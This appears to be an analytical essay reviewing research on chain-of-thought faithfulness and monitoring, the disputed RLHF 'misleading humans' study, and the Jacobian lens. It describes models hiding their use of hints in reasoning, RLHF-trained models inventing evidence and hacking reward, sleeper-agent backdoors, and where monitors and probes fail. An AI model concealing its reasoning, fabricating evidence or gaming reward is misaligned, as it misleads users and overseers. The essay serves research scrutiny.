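METR tested the idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B by making the clues harder. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems with whole-number answers, which are very hard to guess. It gave each model only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

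To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked the models to state a clue's answer immediately. If a model was right no more than 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. Every model solved the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic at least 99% of the time without reasoning, which confirms the commenter's description of them.

METR then scored the chains of thought by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue. A chain of thought also meets the relaxed standard if it shows every major step from the clue to the answer, even if the model misstates where the steps came from. For example, a model that claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7 fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one.

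By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, and it suspects that the model may simply have solved the problem in all three. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR's result therefore does not overturn the original finding, but it shows that a chain of thought can reveal what the model did even when it misdescribes why.

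METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, try to detect clue use from the problem, the chain of thought and the final output, without seeing the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue was so easy that the tested model needed no reasoning to use it. This is METR's best evidence that an unfaithful chain of thought can be informative.

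As with the Gemini probes, false alarms are a problem when bad behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 were bad, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each bad run it caught. METR acknowledges that the detector's error rates may be too high for some real uses. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the model could not solve the problems in the runs with clues but could sometimes solve those in the runs without clues. The detector may therefore have partly learned to detect when a model had answered a problem that was too hard for it.

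METR agrees with the earlier studies that nobody should take a chain of thought at face value, and that simple behaviour, such as flattering a user or taking an applicant's race into account when judging a CV, may leave no trace in it. It calls its own setup unnatural, since a special prompt told the models to use the clues, and says that it did not design the experiments to assess monitoring in real use. Tamera Lanham, who led the 2023 study, is also one of METR's authors, so the critics and the people replying to them overlap.

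METR's reassurance also covers less as models improve, because it applies only to reasoning that a model cannot do without writing it out. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning internally, so a clue that a model needed a chain of thought to use in 2025 may not require one now.

### Leaving out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that the hint test doesn't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one. A model does many computations in parallel, so any short text about them has to leave most of them out. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, though they don't require a text to mirror every internal step.

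Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then sampled 128 responses to each question, kept those where the model switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. They reasoned that this chance should rise with k if the explanations are merely incomplete, and stay flat if they are unfaithful. With the hint about a professor, the chance rose to nearly 90% for one model at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. With a fake answer key or black squares marking the answer, it hardly rose.

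The 90% sounds better than it is. If each explanation has a chance q of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁶,

which reaches 90% when q is only about 13%. A monitor that reads one chain of thought, as monitors normally do, could therefore miss the hint 87% of the time. The abstract also attributes the increase to larger "token budgets", but the experiment allowed more explanations, not longer ones.

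Their second argument is stronger. Let x be a question and c the chain of thought the model writes for it, and let x′ and c′ be the same question with a hint and the chain of thought that follows. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the hint's influence has two parts:

direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures what happens when the model sees the text written under the hint's influence but not the hint itself. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, even though the researchers used only texts that did not mention the hint. The text therefore helped produce the answer and did not just justify it afterwards.

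However, a chain of thought can influence an answer and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. If a model argues for B because a professor favoured B, and presents the argument as its own, the argument may well push the model towards B. But someone checking whether the model defers to authority would learn nothing from the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether models report a known influence, and they treat the flat results for two of their hints as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness. They tested no large models or models trained to reason. Incomplete explanations can be a problem for monitoring in their own right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases outside the hint test where a chain of thought asserts no false cause, but nobody could predict the model's action from reading it.

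### What a rate leaves out

A percentage is more precise than the word "unfaithful", but it can mislead just as badly when reported without the test conditions. DeepSeek R1 is a good example because several teams have given it hints. Besides Chen and Young, they include James Chua and Owain Evans, whose result Barez and colleagues cite, and Cornish and Rogers, whose result Young cites.

| Study | Conditions | How often R1 acknowledged the hint |
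|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Hints in the prompt | 59% |
| Young | Six more explicit hints, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young | The same responses, with a keyword search followed by three other judges | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful hints in logic puzzles | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints in logic puzzles | Under 2% |

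Young suggests that the gap from Chen's figure comes from the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of Young's twelve models when judged by Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%, and first under the other method, with 98.9%.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the hint test on thirty models in 2026 and also failed to reproduce Chen's figures for R1. When they used Claude 3 Opus as the judge, R1's faithfulness was close to the published number, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same responses as far more faithful. Without correct labels, Redwood could not say which judge was right.

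Redwood's study also corrected Anthropic's claim, made in its reports on recent models, that the hint test no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using hints. Redwood found that every Claude model it tested still used them, though newer ones did so less often. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, even after Redwood removed questions that the models sometimes solved without help. Many recent models show only a summary of their reasoning, so their acknowledgment rates are not directly comparable with those of older models.

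*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. It tested fifteen models on pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where giving the same answer to both would be contradictory. For example, when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other.

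The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no". By this measure, the rates ranged from 0.04% of 4,834 pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The range was 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter for ambiguous questions, so some of the apparent unfaithfulness had come from those questions.

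Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge a hint about 75% of the time in one study and was unfaithful on 0.04% of pairs in another. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of the cases where a planted hint had changed the answer, while the second is a share of all pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to contradict itself. The second figure may also understate unfaithfulness in general, because the method detects only biases strong enough to produce contradictions.

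"Not always faithful" is accurate for all of these results, but a single failure would make it true, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Arcuschin and colleagues make up for this by giving several rates in their abstract. They also describe the failures as "real, though rare", and say they are not recommending that people abandon chains of thought. They consider the text better for spotting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

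In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR briefly summarizes its own study by saying that if a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for a monitor to tell that the model had used it. The condition is part of the finding, so someone repeating that sentence would find it hard to leave out.

Even specialists sometimes lose a paper's careful wording when they cite it. Young cites Arcuschin and colleagues as finding that reasoning in natural settings is "also frequently unfaithful". Young may have read an earlier version of the paper that reported higher rates, but "frequently" is a poor description even of those.

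## The disputed evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made their models better at convincing people that an answer was right, but no better at answering correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment's code may explain much of this result. Their critique appeared on LessWrong and then in the blog post track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper. Its caveats are unusually clear, but a few of its sentences claim more than its evidence supports.

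### More convincing but no more correct

Raters can reward only what looks good to them, so RLHF could in theory teach a model to hide its mistakes. In earlier experiments, models misled people mostly because researchers deliberately pushed them to, for example by training in a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). Wen and colleagues wanted to show that this could also happen without anyone intending it, "under a standard RLHF pipeline". They called this U-Sophistry (U for "unintended"). Samuel Bowman is a co-author of this paper too.

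The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. A reward model, which stands in for human raters, scored each response. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained for this task and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset and earned reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

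People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 programmers had up to ten minutes per program. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as correct. It rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the readers, depending on the reward model, and for 90% of the programmers, so the increase did not come from just a few judges. The evidence was weaker for programming (p = 0.049) than for reading (p = 0.003 with either reward model).

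The judges' explanations suggest how the trained models misled them. One model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on writing their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The version written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

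Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The researchers took this as evidence that their training code worked and that flaws in the ordinary reward caused the problem. The result also fits the critics' account, in which the ordinary reward for the reading task was much more flawed than the paper's readers knew.

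The paper's stated limitations are that it covered only two kinds of task, did not compare judges of different ability, and assessed only whether each output was correct. They do not include the faults that the critics later found.

### The claim about probes

Wen and colleagues also reported a negative finding about probes. Earlier researchers had used a probe to detect incorrect programs written by a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor, with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models. They replaced the original probe with a small neural network, searched over several training settings and layers, and reported the best score. The probe still worked well on the sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Reporting the best score favours the probe, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the failure.

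The abstract reports this as a finding that probing "does not generalize to U-Sophistry". The body of the paper concludes more carefully that a method for detecting one kind of misleading output might not detect the other. The experiment supports this version better, because it tested only one family of probes.

The probe may also have failed for a reason that has little to do with its quality. A sleeper agent writes faulty code on purpose, but a model trained with RLHF may not know that its program is wrong. If so, its activations might contain no sign of deception. The result would still be bad news for anyone hoping to catch convincing mistakes with a probe, but it would be weak evidence about whether probes can catch lies. The critique doesn't discuss the probe experiment.

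### What the critics found in the code

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend the paper by replacing human feedback with feedback from AI. They ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model and got the same pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the published model from before RLHF chose B for 88.5% of questions, which the original authors had not known.

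The critics then found that the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, although Llama 2, the model in training, could read 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A model that guessed on those validation questions and answered the rest correctly would score about 57%, so Llama 2 had little room to improve by being right.

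That estimate is rough. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, so its judgement was good but not perfect. The critics also asked whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, so text with a useful hint could still count as insufficient.

The second fault was that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's response, but none of the story. It therefore couldn't check whether an answer was correct or whether a quotation was genuine. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the story, so it could learn only which arguments tended to sound like those for correct answers.

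Together, the two faults left the model with little to learn except how to sound convincing. It usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Inventing evidence was therefore a good strategy, and the human judges saw the model do it.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper mentions neither feature of the setup. This is nearly right, although a table in the paper's appendix does leave the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could not have learned from the table what either model saw.

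The critics found a milder version of the first fault in the programming task. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected about 35% of them by the critique's summary and about 30% by its detailed account. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense style that confused the judges. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect. The critique therefore casts much less doubt on the 18.3% increase than on the 24.1% increase.

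### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues next repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This run changed more than access to the story. Many of the stories were too long for Llama 2, so the critics switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model. They also told the model to reason before answering, rather than answer first as in the original. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's prompt and adjusted several training settings by hand.

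The critics ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a setup to see what it contributes, to separate the effect of the story from that of the other changes. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the critics found no reward hacking, which they defined as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in accuracy.

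| Access to the story | Model and prompts | Accuracy | Reward hacking, as the critics define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Original | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Restricted | New | Little better than chance | No |
| Full | New | 49% to 72% | No |
| Full | Original | Not tested | Not tested |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the missing text stopped the model from learning to answer correctly. They don't show that the missing text caused the reward hacking, since neither row had any. The first two rows differ in the model, the prompts and the training settings, so any of these might explain the difference in reward hacking. The critics, who had a limited academic budget, did not test these separately. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors.

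One of the prompt changes is a plausible candidate. In the new setup, the reward model's prompt marks which quotations appear in the story and includes a warning not to trust the others. A reward model could then penalize invented quotations without seeing the story. If the marking remained in place during the ablation, as the description suggests, the marking removed one of the main ways the original model had misled people.

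The critics argue that the exact cause matters little, because the original result is fragile either way. If switching to Llama 3.1 removed the reward hacking, the result may not hold for other models, and if the new prompts removed it, the result may not hold in a slightly more realistic setup. This is a good argument against generalizing from the original experiment, but it doesn't show that the two faults produced the result.

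Their definition of reward hacking also makes the ablation look more decisive than it is. Wen and colleagues claimed that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more correct. That claim does not require accuracy to fall, and in their own experiment it fell by only about two points. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, the model may have been behaving much like the original one.

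The size of the improvement is also uncertain, though this is a smaller issue. In the critique's appendix, accuracy rises from 36% to 70% during training. A score of 36% is well below chance on a question with two options, and the critics report that the model sometimes ran out of space before answering. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to finish its answers, though this could hardly explain a final accuracy of more than 70%.

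### Caveats and overstatement in the same critique

In a paragraph labelled "quick caveats" directly after the abstract, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question what the paper's experiments show about standard RLHF, which uses ratings from annotators. Later they call the underlying risk plausible, "especially for future models and training regimes".

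They also state openly, in a heading, that their failed replication covered "1 out of 1 setting we studied". Readers also need to know that the original paper had three settings: two reward models for the reading task and one reward for programming. The title, which is the same in the LessWrong version, is phrased as a question about whether the evidence is valid.

The critics called their empirical evidence "not comprehensive" on LessWrong and "only partial" in the ICLR version, where they added that the bugs alone are enough to "threaten the validity of the conclusions". The addition seems reasonable, because a reward model that does not receive the story is a reason to doubt the experiment even if nobody reruns it, and "threaten" does not imply that the conclusions are false.

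Other sentences in the summary are much stronger, including the claim that fixing the faults "completely reverses the results of the paper". The corrected run reversed the result on accuracy, but the paper's main result was about people, and the critics did not repeat the human study. Higher accuracy would not settle whether training made the model more misleading, because a model can make fewer mistakes while the remaining ones become more convincing. The false positive rate measures the share of wrong answers that judges accept. In an invented example, a model gives 50 wrong answers out of 100 before training, and judges accept 20 of them, a rate of 40%. After training, it gives only 28 wrong answers, but judges accept 17 of them, a rate of 61%.

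The critics reply that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, a point they take from the original paper. That makes it less likely that the corrected model would mislead people as often, but this is still a prediction because the critics did not run the experiment.

The critique also says that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", meaning the two faults in the reading task. Its own ablation contradicts this, because no reward hacking occurred even though both faults were present. A few lines earlier, the same summary reports that switching models and making minor fixes was enough to eliminate the reward hacking. Both sentences are also in the ICLR version.

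The critique's most careful statement of its finding is that "much of" the misleading behaviour may plausibly be an artefact of an unrealistic setup, and quoting it gives a fair account of the evidence. But the critique also overstates its finding with the phrase "completely reverses", which, when quoted, gives the impression that a full replication failed.

### The original authors' reply

The LessWrong version includes a response from the original authors. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the experiment studied what happens when supervision is flawed. They also say they did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or reward deception directly. In their view, using an exploitable reward does not mean intending the exploitation. They add that intention is "a spectrum" and that they stand by their claim.

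It is fair to call the behaviour "unintended", because a developer who made these mistakes would probably be surprised to end up with a model that invents evidence. The critics' suggestion that the study belongs with work on intentional deception depends on treating an unrealistic setup as a deliberate attempt to produce the behaviour.

The authors' defence of the setup's realism is weaker. They point out that common training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. That may be true, but shortening some inputs is very different from removing the information needed for nearly nine questions in ten. A company that noticed this would probably choose shorter texts or another task.

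They also say that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who lack time to check long documents. They cite debate experiments in which the judges could not read the whole text either. The critics answer that those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opposing debater. Two other differences seem important. The human judges in the paper's study could see the story beside the argument, so the reward model had less information than the people it represented. The advisers in the debate experiments had also read the text, whereas in the RLHF experiment neither the model giving the answer nor the model judging it had seen most of the story.

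This limits what the experiment implies about more capable AI. Many researchers worry that a future system could have the right answer and persuade a less informed person of the wrong one. The model in the reading task usually lacked the information to determine the right answer. Its behaviour was closer to bluffing, which is also a problem, but developers can reduce it by giving the model that information.

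Finally, the authors argue that researchers should study how details such as shortened inputs affect deception. The critique supports this point, even though it treats those details as bugs. The paper's claim would have been narrower and harder to attack if it had presented the result as an effect of RLHF in cases where neither model can check the answer. The ICLR version of the critique omits the authors' section defending their work and keeps only a brief summary of their position.

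### How later readers have used the two papers

One commenter on the LessWrong post praised the critics and listed several papers that cite the original study as a natural example of misalignment, meaning one that arises from ordinary training. The citing authors had good reason to read it that way, because Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with an earlier study whose rewards were "designed to be hacked" and said that their own effect emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". The commenter added that neither they nor the citing authors had understood the study as a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Wen and colleagues used that term in their reply.

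The commenter suggested replacing the claim that RLHF misleads users by default with the claim that a buggy version of RLHF might produce a misleading model. The replacement claim is close to what the critique supports for the reading task, but too broad for the programming task, where the critics doubted that the faults explained most of the effect. The commenter also planned to be more cautious about the first author's other papers, although the critique contains no evidence about them.

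Even this careful reader was unsure which changes the ablation had kept. The critique lists full access to the story first, the new model second and the new prompts third. It then labels the ablation "1 + 3", which would mean that the model had the full story, but the accompanying text makes clear that it did not. The labelling mistake matters because readers needed to understand this experiment to see that "entirely due to" was wrong.

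Two later papers, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), cite the original work. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which studies whether models disclose their failures under reinforcement learning, cites the critique, so at least some researchers in the area know about it. Three papers are too few to show whether the critique has changed how people usually describe the original result.

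A later author could cite the original accurately by saying that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people on two tasks, and that on one of them the reward model lacked the text needed to check the answers. An author who also cites the critique should add that its corrected run measured accuracy on that task alone and did not test whether people were still misled.

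## The Jacobian lens and its failed replication on GPT-2

The critics of the RLHF study reran part of an experiment without measuring its main outcome. Similarly, a negative result on the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, did not test the claim made in the original paper. The result showed that the lens did badly at predicting the next words of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but the original paper had already reported that the lens is bad at predicting the next word.

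### Three lenses

Every lens method ends with the step that a model applies to its last layer. This step rescales the activations and multiplies them by a fixed matrix U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The lenses differ in what they first do to h, the activations at an intermediate layer:

logit lens: U · norm(h)

tuned lens: U · norm(Ah + b)

Jacobian lens: U · norm(Jh)

In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which uses h unchanged. This can work because each layer adds to the activations instead of replacing them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which corrects for differences in how layers encode information. For each layer, a matrix A and a list of constants b are trained so that the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

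Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic calculate their matrix J from the model itself, as they explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each activation at position t would change each last-layer activation at position t′, the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

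Averaging across prompts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effects in a single context. In an invented example, strengthening a "basketball" pattern raises the score of "basketball" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three prompts, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. The averages are 0.3 and 0, so only the consistent effect remains.

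An average can also misrepresent the things it averages. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the individual ones. They show that J responds to a pattern v in proportion to

a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v),

where a is the average size of the pattern's effect on the last layer, ρ_τ is how steady the effect stays from one token to the next, and ρ_c is how similar it is across contexts. The last two range from 0 to 1. The topic of a document changes slowly, so it scores well on steadiness, while the type of word due next changes all the time and scores badly. This suggests that the lens discards some of the information a model needs to predict its next word.

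### What the paper claimed

Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models keep a small set of word-like representations that they can report on and reason with, while most of their processing happens elsewhere. They compare this to the global workspace theory of human consciousness, in which the brain broadcasts a few items at a time to many separate processes.

Much of their evidence comes from changing the activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer, replacing the lens's pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it answer rugby. The researchers also split the model's representation of each concept into the part that a few lens patterns could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder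 did so in 5%.

To compare the three lenses, they wrote six kinds of prompt in which the model has to infer an intermediate idea that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the answer was "red" and the intermediate idea was Mars. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate ideas best on all six kinds, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate idea.

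The ranking was different for predicting the model's next word. The tuned lens was best, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they want to see the steps leading to an answer rather than the answer.

The paper states several limits. The lens can identify only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The researchers could not make sense of some readouts, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) offers an explanation for the noise. J replaces all the later layers with one linear step, and in Qwen3-8B this caused larger errors for layers further from the output.

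Gurnee and colleagues also say that they don't know whether smaller models have such a workspace. They decline to claim that monitoring it would be "sufficient for alignment monitoring", because a well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace.

### Four claims and four verdicts

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had published the negative results on SAEs, to review the paper publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he divides it into four claims and judges each separately.

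| Claim | Nanda's verdict |
|---|---|
| Scientific: models have a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate steps | Persuaded, but not of every detail about its properties |
| Methodological: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both find this space, and the Jacobian lens is better | Persuaded, but finds this much less interesting |
| Practical: the Jacobian lens is useful, for example in alignment audits | Somewhat persuaded; expects it to suggest hypotheses, miss things and raise many false alarms |
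| Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion; does not feel qualified to judge |

Separating the claims lets readers judge how far a later failure should change their minds. If the lens turned out to be no better than the logit lens, the second claim would be false, but the first could still be true, because the logit lens finds much of the same content. If the lens raised too many false alarms to be useful in audits, only the third claim would be in doubt.

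Nanda and two junior researchers also tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged over 25 prompts and left out the first four tokens of each, where the activations were unusually large. They had to write new test questions suited to a weaker model.

The results were mixed. Swapping patterns had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports, and telling the model to think about something worked moderately well. Nanda counts translation, typing errors and word association as successes among the six kinds of prompt used to compare lenses. He includes word association despite its poor scores because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. On questions that need two facts in sequence, swapping the intermediate idea seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda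 suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that a model may represent similarly.

Nanda reports the last two kinds in one sentence, writing that poetry and arithmetic "both failed to replicate" and that this was "plausibly due to experimenter error or worse model capabilities". This wording is good in that it plainly calls the result a failure, and anyone who quotes the whole sentence will pass on the caveat. However, both suggested explanations attribute the failure to something other than the method, and the review describes no test of either. Poems and arithmetic had also supplied some of the paper's evidence that he found most compelling.

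Positive summaries, like negative ones, can omit the scope of a result. The summary at the top of the review says only that the team "replicated the core claims". That is defensible if the core claim is that a cognitive space exists, but a reader who stops there won't learn that two of the six comparisons failed and a third was ambiguous.

### The test on GPT-2

A self-described beginner, using AI-written code, then compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 and published the results in a forum post. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million.

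The first measure was the median rank, over 60 prompts, that each lens gave to the word the model would go on to predict. On the small model, the logit lens ranked this word between about 1st and 43rd in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested, placing it in the thousands at early layers and in the top 40 only at the last two.

The second measure was how much probability each lens, reading from layer 9, gave to each of the next five tokens. The author expected the Jacobian lens to do better because it takes later positions into account, but it trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats (units of log-probability) at every distance. This means the logit lens typically gave those tokens between 3,000 and 8,000 times as much probability.

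The author made two careful checks of the code. Setting J to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the calculated Jacobians matched the effects of small changes made directly to the network. A simple programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation. Five further tests varied the setup:

| Change | Result on the first measure |
|---|---|
| 150 sequences to calculate J, up from 30 | Lost at all 11 layers |
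| Removing a bias towards common words that both lenses share | Both lenses got much worse; lost at all 11 layers |
| Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J | Won at 7 of 11 layers, by predicting filler such as commas and spaces |
| Leaving out the first 16 or 32 tokens of each sequence | Average rank at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 and then 408; lost at all 11 layers |
| Using GPT-2 medium | Won at 1 of 23 layers |

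The Jacobian lens's single win on the medium model is doubtful, because the post gives its rank as 221 and the logit lens's as 220, which would be a narrow loss.

The third test is a good example of how to treat a surprising success. The author checked the words behind the seven wins and found only nine different top-ranked words across all 60 prompts, so the sparse version of J was scoring well without picking up anything specific to the prompt. The author warns that a lens can score well on this kind of measure by favouring common words.

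The author first worried about using too few sequences, since the paper used about 1,000. The number probably matters less than it seems, because in the paper's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both other lenses at finding intermediate ideas with as few as 10 prompts.

The fourth test points to a more serious problem. Something was distorting the lens on GPT-2, and the standard recipe did not correct for it. Leaving out the first tokens improved the early-layer ranks about twentyfold on GPT-2 but made no meaningful difference on Sonnet. Removing the bias towards common words also pushed the correct word down to 40,992nd at the first layer, well below the roughly 25,000th place expected from a random ordering. The best setting still lost everywhere, so the distortion may not be the whole explanation.

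### Whether next-word prediction tests the claim

The first measure repeats a comparison in which the Jacobian lens had already done worse in the original paper. Finding the same ranking on GPT-2 is useful to anyone who wants to predict that model's next word from its activations, but it is not evidence against the paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate which token is likely to come next, while the Jacobian lens describes how an activation influences the model's output.

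The second measure is a fairer challenge to the lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as finding a model's potential to say a word "in the future", and Nanda attributes most of its advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later tokens. The Jacobian lens gave the next five tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did, so it did badly at something close to what it is described as doing.

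But a model can be disposed to say a word without being about to say it. When Sonnet thought about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens correctly showed "orange". The second measure would count that readout as an error, because "orange" appeared nowhere in the next five tokens. Most of any five tokens are also ordinary words such as "the", which depend on the immediate grammar, and according to Ostrow and colleagues, the averaging weakens that kind of information.

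A direct test would give GPT-2 problems with a known intermediate step and look for that step in the readout. This may be impossible on such a small model. If GPT-2 can't work out the step, no lens can find it, and we would learn nothing about the lens from the failure. The post also includes no experiments that swap or remove patterns, though such experiments provided much of the paper's evidence.

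*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) comes closer to testing the original claim by comparing how well the two lenses detect words that the Italian model Minerva-7B represents but suppresses. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens detected 25 cases and the logit lens 21. The lenses disagreed on four cases, all in the Jacobian lens's favour, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the lowest value possible with four disagreements, so the test could not have reached 0.05. Under the heading "What we could not establish", the paper says that the gap is consistent in direction but not established by the test. This reports the result openly without claiming that the lenses perform equally well.

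### Why GPT-2 is an unusual case

The Jacobian lens is meant to correct the logit lens where layers encode information differently, so it can add little where the logit lens already works. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens "works reasonably well for GPT-2" but fails on several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had most recently read. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) also finds that the logit lens works adequately on GPT-2 and agrees less with trained lenses as models get larger.

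Size is not the only factor, because OPT-125M is almost exactly as big as GPT-2 small. OPT-125M would have been a better second model than GPT-2 medium, because it would have helped show whether the Jacobian lens fails on small models in general or only where the logit lens is already strong. The author could have run it on the same computer.

### The headline, the summary and the open questions

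The post reports as its main result that the lens "does not work on GPT-2 small or medium". This is better than many headlines because it names both models, but "does not work" leaves out the task. The summary also names the models and says the experiment "directly tests" the paper's claim about why the logit lens fails. It adds that the lens lost in every stress test, although in one test the lens won at seven layers, for a bad reason the post explains later.

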